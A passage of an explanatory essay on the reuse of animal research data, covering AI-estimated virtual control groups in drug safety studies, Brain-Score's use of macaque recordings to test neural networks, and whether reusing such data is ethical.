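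Stricter matching reduces these errors but soon leaves few animals from past studies to reuse. For example, 189 studies in Roche's records gave 119 different descriptions of the liquid that carried the drug. *GanCtrl*, a 2026 paper, tries to avoid the problem by using an AI model to estimate control results from the treated animals in the same study. Its estimates came close to real controls on 38 laboratory measurements. This removes the differences between old and new studies, but the model has to infer which changes the drug caused without data from any untreated animals in that study.

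Virtual controls also depend on continuing to collect data from live ones. If every laboratory stopped using live controls today, the newest records would be five years old in 2031, and nobody would know what had changed since. If a laboratory kept live controls in one out of five studies to refresh its records, it would reduce its animal use by an average of 20% instead of 25%.

### Monkeys, mice and neural networks

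AI researchers use public animal data mainly to compare artificial neural networks with brains. Brain-Score, a benchmark launched in 2018, is a well-known example. Its original tests used recordings that neuroscientists made while macaques looked at images, from 88 sites in one part of the visual system and 168 in another. A researcher shows the same images to a neural network and fits a formula that predicts each site's activity from the network's internal activity. The network scores well if the formula also predicts activity for images left out of the fitting.

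Researchers can run this test on hundreds of networks without putting electrodes into another monkey. The number of animal experiments avoided is smaller, because most of these researchers have no animal laboratory and would have studied something else without the recordings. The recordings also cover only the images that the monkeys saw. Testing a theory about how brains follow moving objects may require new recordings, much as testing a new chatbot may require new human judgements.

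Alignment research uses very little animal data. None of the main preference datasets contains any, although PKU-SafeRLHF includes prompts *about* animal abuse. Researchers who study the inner workings of language models borrow some ideas from neuroscience, but they apply them to the models. An alignment paper's statement that it used no new animal subjects is therefore almost always true, but the research wouldn't have used animals anyway. If a form requires an answer about animals, "not applicable" is enough, and researchers shouldn't present the absence of animal subjects as an ethical merit of their work.

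### Does reuse profit from suffering?

One objection to using animal data is that the user benefits from harm the animals never agreed to. When data comes from mistreated people, such as underpaid annotators, someone may still be able to compensate them, or at least ask what they or their families want. Neither is possible for a rat that died in 2015, so refusing to use its records doesn't help the rat or respect any wish it had.

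The case for reusing data from animals depends on whether it spares another animal or helps someone. The usual argument, that leaving the data unused would waste the animal's suffering, is less convincing than it sounds because reuse doesn't benefit that animal either. Virtual controls can spare other animals when they are reliable. Scoring a neural network on monkey data may not spare any monkeys, so its justification is whatever people learn from it.

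A better objection is that reuse could encourage new experiments. A laboratory that wants to record from monkeys can tell the authority weighing harm against benefit that hundreds of AI researchers will use the results. That may be true and a good reason to share the data, but it also makes the experiment easier to approve. The worry is weaker for control rats, because companies used them in safety tests that regulators require rather than to build a database.

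Virtual controls also make each study cheaper, which might lead companies to run more studies. If each study used 25% fewer animals, companies would have to run a third more studies to use as many animals as before. That seems unlikely, since the number of studies depends mostly on how many drugs companies develop and what regulators ask for.

Using virtual controls to spare 20 of the 80 rats doesn't stop anyone from campaigning for the other 60. People who oppose all harmful animal experiments, as the philosopher Tom Regan did, may worry that virtual controls make the experiments look more humane while those 60 rats still die. They could be right about how it looks, but 20 more deaths would be a lot to accept to keep the experiments unattractive.

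Anyone who uses animal data should report where it came from. Duchateau-Nguyen and colleagues do more than most by stating that ethics committees approved the experiments and that all the animals were treated in line with international guidelines and Directive 2010/63/EU. But their records go back to 1971, and the EU adopted the directive only in 2010, so the older studies can't have been designed to follow it. It would be more accurate to give the species, the number of animals, the years, and the approvals they could confirm.
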